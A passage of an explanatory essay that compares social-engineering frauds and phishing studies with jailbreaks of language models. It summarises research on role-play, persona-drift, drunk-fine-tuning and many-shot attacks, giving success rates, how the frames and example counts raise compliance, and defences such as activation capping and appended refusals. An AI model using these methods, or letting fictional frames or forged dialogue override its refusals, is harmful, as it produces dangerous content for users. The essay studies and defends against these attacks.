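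Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson reported a very different result in 1977. They thought Hofling's arrangement had made compliance unusually likely, because the nurses had never heard of the drug and had nobody to ask. In their version, a caller gave the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff and ordered an excessive dose of Valium, a common sedative. The nurses could speak to their colleagues as usual. Only two of the 18 nurses prepared to give the dose.

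The difference between 21 of 22 and two of 18 is far too large to be chance. The cause is harder to establish because Rank and Jacobson changed both the drug and the nurses' access to colleagues. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the eleven years between the studies. Both results are consistent with nurses following an odd order when they assume that the doctor knows something they do not. That assumption is reasonable for a new drug, despite the label, but not for one that a nurse gives every week. A colleague can supply the missing knowledge or confirm that the order is strange.

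The nurses in both studies presumably wanted to help the patient, but those in the second study were better able to check whether the order would help.

### Phishing and the trial at UC San Diego Health

Most impostors now write instead of calling. In phishing, an attacker sends a message that seems to come from an employer, a bank or another trusted sender, so that the recipient will open a harmful link or type in a password. Many employers send their staff imitation phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

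Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested whether these lessons work in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them one imitation phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups received different kinds of lesson after a click, while the fifth saw only an error page. Most earlier workplace studies had lacked such a control group.

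The wording of the email made an enormous difference. The table gives the share of recipients who clicked on six of the ten emails.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no lessons | Clicked, across the four groups with lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |
| Change to dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Traffic or parking violation | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
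| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8% to 10.2% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |

Employees largely ignored the warnings about passwords, perhaps because that trick is well known. They were far more likely to click on a notice about their holidays, which was the most successful email. It looked like ordinary news from an employer, with no threats or claims of police authority, and gave them little reason to be suspicious.

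The lessons lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points on average across all the emails. Ho and colleagues are confident that this effect is real, but it is far smaller than the 29-point difference between the weakest and strongest emails. An employer that sent a strong email in January and a weak one in June could easily credit its training for a drop in clicks that came from the change of email.

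Employees also had to complete a longer security course every year. Those who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the lessons. More than half of the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the lessons. Those who finished an interactive lesson, in which they had to answer questions, were about 19% less likely to fail later than those who received one but didn't finish it. Careful employees may have been more likely to finish, so the lesson may explain only part of the difference. Ho and colleagues doubt that carefulness explains all of it, because employees who finished a lesson without questions did no better afterwards.

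An earlier trial found no benefit from lessons. Over 15 months, Lain and colleagues sent imitation phishing emails to about 14,000 employees of a large company and offered half of them a lesson if they clicked. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports that 801 people in the group with lessons clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without. The lessons may have made some employees feel safer than they were. A later, smaller study by the same team found that lessons helped slightly, but an email that only warned people of consequences worked just as well, so the useful part of a lesson may be the reminder that phishing exists.

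In San Diego, just under 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth. Nearly anyone may click when a message happens to match what they are expecting, so staff can't be divided into gullible people who need training and sensible people who don't. An attacker who can keep trying has a good chance of finding a message that works.

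A click is a much smaller failure than those in Mount Washington. The researchers did not ask anyone to enter a password or send money, and some employees who clicked might have refused to do either. The figures measure how often people briefly trust a false sender, which is the first step in a fraud.

### Colleagues and call-backs

The Salt Lake deputy advised anyone who doubted a caller to hang up, ring the police department and ask it to send an officer. The manager in Mount Washington exposed the hoax in the same way, without having to judge whether the caller sounded honest. People are bad at judging this, and a practised impostor can sound more convincing than some real officers. A call-back avoids the problem because the impostor does not control who answers.

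Asking a colleague can help for a similar reason. The colleague has not spent an hour on the phone, has not taken the earlier steps and may know something the victim does not. This check fails when the colleague trusts the victim without examining the request, as Nix seems to have done with Summers.

Firm rules can also save people from having to detect a lie. In June 2026 American agencies and companies ran a campaign called "Never Ever", which listed things a genuine official or business will never do. For example, the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, says it will never tell anyone to transfer money. Like the rule in the McDonald's manual, this one depends on people remembering it at the right moment.

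The evidence for call-backs and second opinions comes mainly from individual cases and Rank and Jacobson's small experiment. Nobody has tested these checks on the scale of the San Diego trial. They are still more promising than lessons in spotting suspicious emails because, if the employer makes them compulsory, they can work even when the victim suspects nothing.

### What fraud costs and what its victims believe

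Americans reported losing a record of about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, about 25% more than in 2024, according to the FTC. Impostors took $3.5 billion of this, nearly three times as much as in 2020. People posing as government officials took about $920 million.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $20.877 billion in losses from online crime in 2025, up 26% from 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of that. Fraudulent investments cost victims the most, at $8.6 billion. Victims lost another $3 billion to criminals who broke into or imitated business email accounts, often to request a payment in the name of a manager or supplier.

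Complaints to the centre about false government officials rose from about 17,300 in 2024 to nearly 32,500 in 2025, according to Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026). Losses in 2025 came to about $798 million, or roughly $24,500 per complaint. The same victim may report to both agencies, so their totals should not be added together, and many victims report to neither. The totals also don't measure how persuasive the frauds are, because a criminal who contacts a million people can make a fortune even if very few of them comply.

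Some of the costliest frauds start with a false security alert. A caller who claims to be from the victim's bank warns that thieves have got into the account and persuades the victim to move the money somewhere "safe". The FTC notes that often the only limit on such losses is how much money the victim has. The fraud works because victims still care about their savings as much as before.

In most deceptions in this field, the impostor supplies a false fact about who is asking or why, and the victim responds by acting on ordinary values such as thrift, helpfulness or respect for the police. The psychologist Robert Cialdini lists authority as one of seven principles of persuasion, but an impostor's authority depends on a factual claim that someone can check. A user who falsely tells a language model that they have permission for a request makes the same kind of claim.

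Because the victim's values have not changed, learning the truth can quickly end the caller's influence. Summers had followed the caller's instructions for more than three hours, but she stopped when her manager answered the phone. Schein's prisoners, by contrast, took weeks or months at home to reconsider what they had learned in China.

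## Role-play jailbreaks compared with hypnosis

The strip-search caller had to convince people he was a policeman. In a role-play jailbreak, the user may not need to convince the model of anything. The user asks the model to speak as a character or continue a story, so that an answer it would normally refuse to give becomes the natural thing to write next. A model trained on thrillers can predict what a poisoner would tell an apprentice, and the user hopes to get the poisoner's answer instead of the assistant's.

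A role-play jailbreak can state the harmful request openly. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote four frames that presented harmful requests as academic research, military intelligence work, a security exercise or a historical study, and tested them on four small open-weight models. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the requests without a frame, depending on the model and the set of requests, but only 0% to 10.4% with one. For three of the models, the framed version also left out a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant, so the frame may not explain the whole drop.

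A second experiment kept the standing instructions the same and divided each frame into a character, a scene, and closing instructions about the task and the answer's format. In prompts without a character, adding the scene to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the closing instructions to the scene raised it by 53.7. Adding a character to both raised it by another 12.4. The character may therefore matter less than the name "role-play jailbreak" suggests, although the other two parts may already have raised compliance too high for it to rise much further.

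### A model as a player of roles

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a role. The software puts a hidden passage introducing a helpful assistant before the conversation, and the model continues the text as such a character plausibly would. But the user's words enter the same context, and as the conversation grows, they can add to or overwrite the original description until the most plausible continuation is that of a quite different character. The novels, film scripts and news stories in the training data contain many possible characters, including the rejected lover and the AI that turns on its makers.

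Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. Their example is a guessing game in which the user asks the model to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. A person would choose an object at the start, but the model only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits the answers just as well. Similarly, a conversation is compatible with many characters, and fewer of them fit as it continues.

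On this account, a jailbreak shows that the model can produce an unpleasant character. It does not expose the model's true self, because the polite assistant was a role too. In their phrase, "it is role-play all the way down". Orne's simulating subjects, by contrast, were students with their own opinions who were pretending for an afternoon.

However, Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, and they said it was unclear how well the account would hold after further training. Post-training rewards one character across a huge number of conversations, which could make the assistant more than one role among many.

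### Locating the assistant persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default persona in three open models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They had each model play 275 characters, including a gamer, an oracle and a ghost. They collected 1,200 answers per character, discarded those in which the model had not taken on the role, and averaged the activations over the rest. They did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self.

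Each average is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues calculated the direction in which the characters differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as evaluators and consultants. The default assistant was almost at the professional end, but not close to either end of the other main directions. The "Assistant Axis" is the direction from the average role-played character to the default assistant.

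The researchers then altered the activations along this axis to test the effect on the models' behaviour. When told to act as a software debugger, Qwen 3 32B, one of the three models, still introduced itself as a language model. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years of experience. When they pushed base models towards the assistant end, those models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants, so post-training seems to have built the assistant partly from the helpful people in the pre-training text.

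*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives a possible reason why fiction can shift a model's persona. Its experiments suggest that switching between the assistant and a role-played character relies partly on the same internal features that distinguish an assistant's answer from a story.

Lu and colleagues tested role-play jailbreaks with 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question from a collection that Shah and colleagues published in 2023. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time with the question alone. These personas were likely to agree to the request, and not every character has this effect. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant on the axis, but playing the demon led to more harmful answers.

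Models also moved away from the assistant end without any jailbreak. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The latest message predicted a model's position well, so the movement could also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's usual range, and it then refused a question about fake passports in half of the reruns.

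Lu and colleagues used the axis to hold two of the models in place. They set a minimum value, τ, for the assistant component of the activations and applied this rule at several of the model's layers:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis, and h·v measures how far the activations lie towards the assistant end. If h·v is below τ, the rule adds back the shortfall; otherwise the last term is zero and nothing changes. This cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. The model often still played the character but steered the answer towards something harmless.

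If harmful answers started at rates of 65% to 88%, a 60% cut would still leave them in roughly 26% to 35% of cases. The model's move away from the assistant persona is therefore a large part of how these jailbreaks work, but probably not all of it.

None of the three models was among the most capable available, and none reasoned before answering in these tests. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 newer models from ten organisations and reports persona drift even in coding, where Lu and colleagues had found little. But its coding sessions were much longer than theirs, and the drift mostly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves. Reasoning models were no more consistent in this respect than non-reasoning ones.

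### Old prompts and recent models

High success rates with prompts from 2023 are weak evidence of how vulnerable the newest models are, because developers can train a model to refuse a prompt once it becomes well known. One famous handwritten persona prompt already fails every time on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested more recent Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Fixed templates, which included an old role-play script as well as ciphers and other disguises, together worked in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. When another AI system wrote a new persuasive version of each request, sometimes using role-play, the rates were 3.00% and 0.42%. The rate was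 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1, but Franco used a different attacking model there, which may explain some of the increase.

A role can also make a model harder to jailbreak. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes an experiment with 15 role prompts that users had shared. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time without a role. Depending on the role, that rate fell by as much as 10 percentage points or rose by as much as 50. In related tests, the effect of the same persona varied widely between models and attacks. A person's hypnotisability is a fairly stable trait, but these results suggest that no single score would describe how vulnerable a model is to role-play.

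### Models trained on drunk people's messages

In September 2026, UNSW Sydney announced a study of language models that write like drunk people. Mackey-Laws (2026), in *Researchers get AI 'drunk' to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots*, reported that these models were more likely to leak secrets and answer harmful questions.

In *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026) trained models further (fine-tuning) on more than 57,000 messages from a Reddit forum about being drunk and a website of regrettable texts. They also trained some models by rewarding them for sounding drunk. Both methods change a model's stored parameters, so they are not jailbreaks in the sense used here. For comparison, the researchers prompted models to write like a drunk person.

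In one study, GPT-4 complied with 21% of 100 harmful requests when prompted to act drunk and 41% after fine-tuning. The researchers also gave it stories in which someone confides a secret. *"Drunk" AI is terrible at keeping secrets* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the original GPT-4 judged it acceptable to reveal the secret in 6% of cases, compared with 54% when prompted to act drunk and 75% after fine-tuning. But the original GPT-4's own replies gave secrets away 100% of the time, and the drunk versions' replies did so slightly less often.

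It is also unclear how much drunkenness contributed to the harmful answers. Shetty and colleagues don't report how often the original models complied with the same 100 requests, so the increase in compliance is unknown. They did train models on ordinary conversations with added typing errors.

| Model | Prompted to act drunk | Fine-tuned on drunk messages | Fine-tuned on ordinary messages with typing errors |
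|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 41% | not tested |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 51% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 63% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 74% | 85% |

Compliance was 11 and 13 points higher with drunk messages than with misspelt ones on the two Llama models, but 11 points lower on Mistral. Earlier research had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, which could explain much of the effect. Orne compared hypnosis to a drink that gives people an excuse. The prompt to act drunk is at least somewhat like that, but fine-tuning makes a lasting change that no hypnotist could make by talking to someone for an hour.

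### The case for a parallel with hypnosis

Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani argue in *Automatic minds* (2025) that hypnotised people and language models have deep similarities in how they process information. The first is automatic responding. In the Stroop test, people name the ink colour of a printed word, which is harder when the word spells a different colour, because reading is automatic. Riva and colleagues cite evidence that hypnosis makes this interference stronger. They compare this automatic response to the way a model produces each word from the patterns in its context, without checking whether the result is true. In their view, this is why models can state falsehoods so fluently.

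Riva and colleagues explain the similarity with Norman and Shallice's theory of mental control, in which one system chooses among routine actions and a supervisory system intervenes when a situation is new or difficult. They think that hypnosis weakens the supervisory system and that a model has no real equivalent of it. In a model, the user's prompt temporarily fills that role.

Weak self-monitoring should produce characteristic mistakes. Brain imaging suggests that hypnosis reduces activity in a region that detects conflicts, and hypnotised people may confidently report things that never happened. Models also contradict themselves and invent facts without any sign of doubt. Riva and colleagues accept that models can check themselves to some extent, but consider this ability unreliable.

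The last parallel Riva and colleagues draw is dependence on context. A person absorbed in a suggestion may give it more weight than what they know about the world, and a model similarly often accepts a false premise in a prompt and builds on it. They compare prompts that give a model a role, such as expert biologist, to a hypnotist's suggestions. They also recommend clearing a model's context after an attack, as a hypnotist reorients someone at the end of a session.

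They acknowledge that a model has no body, feelings or lifetime of memories, so the likeness is only in how the two systems work. They also expect susceptibility to vary between models, as it does between people, and smaller models to be more suggestible. Fable 5.1's result shows that newer models are not always less suggestible.

### Whether suggestion overrides a person's goals

Riva and colleagues claim that hypnotic suggestions can override a person's moral, habitual or personal goals, and they use this as a model for AI systems that pursue goals their overseers did not intend. But the claim fits badly with the Sydney experiment. Students pretending to be hypnotised did the same dangerous things as the hypnotised ones, so the experiment doesn't show that hypnosis overrode anyone's values.

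The claim also fits badly with cold control theory, which Riva and colleagues themselves use. According to that theory, hypnotised people act on their own intentions without noticing them, so suggestion does not force them to act against their goals.

If hypnosis does not override people's goals, it cannot explain how a jailbreak overrides a model's refusal. Even then, hypnotised people can be prone to false memories and highly responsive to context, and these similarities to language models may help explain why models make things up.

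### Models that reason before answering

The claim that models lack supervision is harder to defend now that many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. Riva and colleagues discuss the earlier practice of users telling a model to think step by step. They regard the instruction as external supervision and the reasoning as more pattern completion. But developers now train models to reason without being told to, so the user no longer has to provide that supervision.

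This reasoning can supervise the model even if it is pattern completion, as long as an objection in the reasoning changes the answer. For example, a model that writes "this would help someone make a weapon" and then refuses has, in practice, supervised itself.

Even models without written reasoning have some kind of check. Those that Chowdhury and colleagues tested refused up to 99.4% of harmful requests made directly, which a system with no supervision would be unlikely to do. Role-play therefore defeats a safeguard that usually works, and a general lack of supervision cannot explain why that safeguard fails inside a story.

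Written reasoning does not always prevent harmful answers either. Chowdhury and colleagues cite work by Qin and colleagues in which role-playing models identified the risk in their reasoning but still gave the harmful answer. This is closer to Riva and colleagues' picture of weak control than to a complete lack of monitoring.

### Hypnotised or simulating

A role-playing model might resemble either a hypnotised subject or one pretending to be hypnotised. Jailbreak success rates cannot distinguish these possibilities, since both kinds of subject in the Sydney experiment did nearly the same things. Their experiences differed because those pretending knew they were acting.

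Chowdhury and colleagues provide some evidence for the simulator. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured how differently the model represented the two. When a role-play frame succeeded, 75% to 80% of the normal difference remained at the words of the request, but only 9% to 14% remained at the point where the answer begins. When the model refused despite the frame, 26% to 30% remained at that point. These results, from three models and one set of requests, suggest that the model still distinguished a harmful request from a harmless one, but that the story weakened the influence of that distinction on the answer.

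In another test, the researchers moved the activations at the start of the answer back towards their normal pattern, and with the best settings the model refused every time. They chose those settings using the same requests, so the perfect score overstates how well this works, but it does show that these activations affect refusal. Related changes to parts of the frame also made some models refuse many harmless requests.

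The result counts against the idea that role-play works mainly by making a model falsely believe that the request is harmless. If a fictional setting reassured a model as the laboratory reassured Orne's subjects, the difference between harmful and harmless requests should have shrunk at the request itself, but it mostly did not. Such reassurance would also be mistaken, because instructions for making a weapon work just as well when a fictional character gives them.

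A jailbroken model could still resemble a hypnotised subject. Orne's example of the unseen chair suggests that hypnotised people can also register something that does not affect what they say. Some researchers describe a "hidden observer", a separate part of the mind that follows events without influencing them. A model that represents a request as harmful and answers it anyway would also fit that description.

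Stopping the model during the story and asking why it had answered might tell the two apart. A simulator could reply that it was playing a part and that the answer was dangerous, while a hypnotised subject might invent a reason. But the question itself might bring back the assistant persona, as the practical questions did with Qwen. A sensible explanation would then show only what the assistant writes afterwards, and wouldn't reveal what the model represented while playing the character.

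A better test would examine the model while it is still in character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to this problem, using an internal direction that Marks and Tegmark (2024) found roughly separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. Suppose a character insists that a dangerous mixture is safe. If the probe still marks the statement as false, the model is more like a simulator saying what the part requires. If the probe marks it as true while the role lasts, the model is more like a hypnotised person to whom the suggested mosquito seems real.

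The evidence so far, from small open models, suggests that a model in a role-play jailbreak is more like a student pretending to be hypnotised than one who is hypnotised, mainly because the model still represents the harm and sometimes mentions it in its written reasoning. But a student who is pretending has reasons to continue, such as wanting to fool an expert, and can decide to stop. If Shanahan and colleagues are right that there is no performer behind a model's roles, there is nobody to make that decision. Whether the model stops depends on how strongly its training favours the assistant role over the character in the story.

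## Many-shot jailbreaks compared with indoctrination

In a many-shot jailbreak, the user gives the model many examples of how a character behaves, rather than describing a character for it to play, as in a role-play jailbreak. The model picks up the pattern through in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives a harmless example of this kind of learning. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and then gives a new English word, the model will translate it without being asked.

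*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when the examples in a prompt are harmful. The attacker invents both sides of a long dialogue, including the assistant's compliant answers, and sends it as a single message with the real request at the end.

Longer contexts had only recently made this practical. At the start of 2023, a model could take in about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a long essay. A year later, some models could take in a million or more, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the research.

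The researchers tried up to 256 examples. On yes-or-no questions about psychopathic attitudes, all five models they tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time once the context held enough examples. They tested more dangerous requests on Claude 2.0, with these compliance rates:

| Examples in the context | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods | Violent or hateful content |
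|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| 128 | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% | 28.9% |
| 205 | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% | 39.1% |

Anyone who had stopped at eight examples would have concluded that the technique did not work.

The examples did not have to match the topic of the final request, as long as they were varied. Examples about discrimination alone did not get the model to answer requests about deception, but a mixture covering every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. The model seems to learn from a varied set how the assistant in the examples treats requests in general.

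### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a simple formula, called a power law:

−E[log P] = C × n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after n examples, log is the natural logarithm, and E means the average over many requests. The minus sign makes the left side positive, so a smaller value means a more likely answer. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls as the attacker adds examples, and the curve never falls below K.

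The next table uses invented numbers to show how the formula works, with K set to zero. In the first case, C is 10 and α is 0.5. With 16 examples, n^(−α) is one divided by the square root of 16, or 0.25, so the right side is 2.5. The corresponding probability is e^(−2.5), or about 8%.

| Examples (n) | C = 10, α = 0.5 | C = 20, α = 0.5 | C = 10, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | almost zero | 0.005% |
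| 4 | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 64 | 29% | 8% | 0.14% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 0.32% |

Doubling C makes the model look much safer in a short test. But the second column is the first one moved down a row, so an attacker with a long enough context can undo the improvement by supplying four times as many examples. Lowering α protects the model far better, because even 256 examples then have very little effect. Raising K would also help, since at K = 3 the probability could never exceed about 5%, however long the prompt.

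Refusal training mostly changed C. Anil and colleagues followed models through supervised training and reinforcement learning, and found that harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but that further examples kept raising their probability at much the same rate as before. They then trained models to resist many-shot attacks with up to ten examples and tested them with up to 30. This training raised the curve but did not flatten it. Anthropic wrote that it had "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

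Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger α, so they needed fewer examples. This would be expected if the attack exploits in-context learning, a useful ability. In-context learning also followed power laws on six sets of harmless questions, including logic puzzles and general knowledge. A defence that stopped a model learning from harmful examples might therefore also stop it learning from translations. But the shape of the curve is only modest evidence of a common mechanism, because Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* that several other formulas fit such data about equally well.

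### Defences and later models

Changing the prompt worked better than further training. When Anil and colleagues added warnings about jailbreaks before and after the user's text, the success rate of a 205-example attack on the deception requests fell from 61% to 2%. Putting examples of refusals before the user's text lowered the rate only to 54%. The researchers had not yet measured whether the warnings made the model less useful.

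These results are now partly out of date. Ackerman and Panickssery, the latter of whom also worked on the 2024 study, later flattened the curve. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper answer or refusal. They also assumed that the company running the model would remove from users' input the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so an attacker would have to use imitations. Together the two measures almost eliminated harmful answers at the greatest length tested, which was at most 48 examples, and the trained model refused fewer harmless requests than before. They tested only one small model with a short context, so the result shows that training can change the slope, but not that the effect would hold over hundreds of examples.

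Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested the attack on some larger models. With 32 examples, it succeeded about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256, it succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. It succeeded much more often on two small open models, up to 74.8% of the time with 32 examples. GPT-4o was far more vulnerable to a different attack that escalated gradually over several turns and succeeded on every request in one collection.

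Their defence is a single example of a refusal, which the software adds after the user's request. It cut the success rate of many-shot attacks to below 5% on every model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. This effect of position may explain why Anil and colleagues gained so little from refusals at the start. With the added example, the two small models refused harmless requests only slightly more often than before.

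Chen and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) covers some newer models and reports jailbreak success rates of 0.27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.53% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 33.07% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But these figures combine various jailbreak methods, so they are only indirect evidence about many-shot attacks. Developers also cannot safely rely on classifiers around the model to stop these attacks. *LongGuard* (2026) examines how such classifiers fail on long inputs, which most of their developers and testers have neglected.

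### Length as a rival explanation

The rise from 0.4% to 72.7% on Claude 2.0 may be partly due to prompt length, since a prompt with 205 examples is far longer than a prompt with one. A matched control would contain equally long harmless text.

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested open Llama and Qwen models and found that harmless examples, and even meaningless filler, often weakened refusals as much as harmful examples did. The length of the prompt alone may therefore explain part of the effect, perhaps because models follow their safety training less reliably in very long contexts.

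Length probably does not explain the whole effect of many-shot jailbreaks. Kim and colleagues opened the prompts in these comparisons with a malicious instruction, so the filler strengthened another jailbreak rather than working alone. Length also cannot easily explain why, on Claude 2.0, examples from several categories worked on deception requests when examples from one category did not. How much length and content each matter may well differ between models.

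### Evidence about what kind of conversation this is

Arora and colleagues explain in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with some expectation and revises it as evidence arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,024 that the assistant in a conversation answers harmful questions, and that each example doubles those odds. After ten examples the odds are even, and after 15 they are 32 to 1. If refusal training cut the starting odds to 1 to 1,048,576, an attacker would need only ten more examples to reach the same odds.

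Arora and colleagues found roughly this when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The training lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but did not stop examples from bringing it back. They do not claim to have proved that models are Bayesian learners.

The account also explains why a model can seem safe and then change quickly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave small open models examples of someone with a particular personality, such as a narcissist. The models' answers changed slowly at first and then abruptly, before levelling off. Later examples counted for less than earlier ones, unlike in the simple doubling above.

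Chen and colleagues examined the activations of two small models while adding examples before the same harmful request. With one example, the activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for other harmful requests, but by 16 they resembled those for harmless ones. The models may still have represented the request as harmful earlier in the prompt. In the role-play experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, the difference between harmful and harmless requests also mostly disappeared where the answer begins, but it remained at the words of the request.

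### Conversion or a local norm

Many-shot jailbreaks and thought reform both surround the target with one-sided examples of what is normal. They have much less in common otherwise.

| | Thought reform in Chinese prisons | Many-shot jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Months or years | Seconds |
| Pressure | Isolation, exhaustion and fear | None needed |
| The target's part | Prisoners had to confess and judge their own past | The attacker writes the assistant's answers |
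| What changes | Outward behaviour, and occasionally lasting beliefs | The model's answers while the examples are in its context; its parameters stay the same |
| How it ends | Most changed beliefs faded within a year of release | The effect stops when the user clears the context |

The forged answers in a many-shot jailbreak are closer to the false evidence that police used on Peter Reilly, who came to doubt his memory of the night his mother died, than to indoctrination in China, where most prisoners still knew what they had and had not done. A model has no separate memory of the conversation to check a false transcript against. Lifton observed that control over a person's surroundings is never complete, but an attacker can write nearly all of a model's context, apart from the developer's standing instructions.

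Chen and colleagues offer the best case for calling the result a conversion. They argue mathematically that processing harmful examples in a prompt has much the same effect on a model's activations as training it on them, and they describe the attack as a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning. But their argument relies on an approximation that holds when the changes are small. Fine-tuning, unlike the attack, also changes the model's stored parameters, so it affects every later conversation.

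A closer human comparison is a clerk who moves to a new branch and sees every colleague approve refunds without a receipt. The clerk will probably do the same without deciding that receipts are pointless, and would ask for them again at a stricter branch. By contrast, Schein's prisoner who accepted that he was a spy had adopted a new standard for judging his whole life.

The model results fit the clerk better. Varied examples of compliance also get the model to comply on new topics, as they would with someone trying to learn what is generally allowed. A single refusal just before the answer can cancel the effect of dozens of them, which would be surprising if the model had formed a lasting conviction. Most of Milgram's subjects also stopped when they saw two others refuse.

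The comparison is limited because most clerks who copy how their colleagues handle refunds would not join them in helping someone build a weapon. People bring values from outside the office, and a serious enough request makes them question the local norm. Claude 2.0 resisted violent and hateful requests longer than other kinds, but with enough examples it answered many of those too. In that respect it was more like someone with no firm limit on what they would do to fit in than like a typical clerk.

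### Assistants that remember

Clearing the context removes the influence only if nothing carries it into the next conversation. Some assistants have persistent memory, which saves information from one session and adds it to the context of later ones. The parameters still do not change, and deleting the saved text should remove its effect. Until then, the same influence might return at the start of every session, much as full-time members of the Unification Church met the same believers every morning.

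*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions persistent memory as a reason to worry that a model's opinions could gradually change. The researchers asked models for their views, had them debate or read, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. In the experiment most like indoctrination, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing. Grok 4 then changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The models' choices in practical tasks also shifted, though not always by the same amount.

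These figures probably overstate how easily a firm position gives way. Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which the two debating models had disagreed, and a before-and-after comparison also counts answers that would have changed anyway if the question had simply been asked twice. More importantly, each test took place within one continuous context. The tests show that one-sided material can shift a model's stated opinions without forged examples of compliance, but they don't show that the shift would survive in saved notes. A brief summary of a conversation would probably lose most of the effect of 200 examples, unless it recorded the conclusion that this user always gets an answer.

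## Persuasion jailbreaks compared with confidence tricks

A persuasion jailbreak only has to give the model a reason to agree, so it doesn't need a fictional character or hundreds of forged examples. The attacker, like a confidence trickster, may lie about who is asking, as the strip-search caller did to restaurant managers. Both may also use praise or a deadline, which has no bearing on whether the request is safe.

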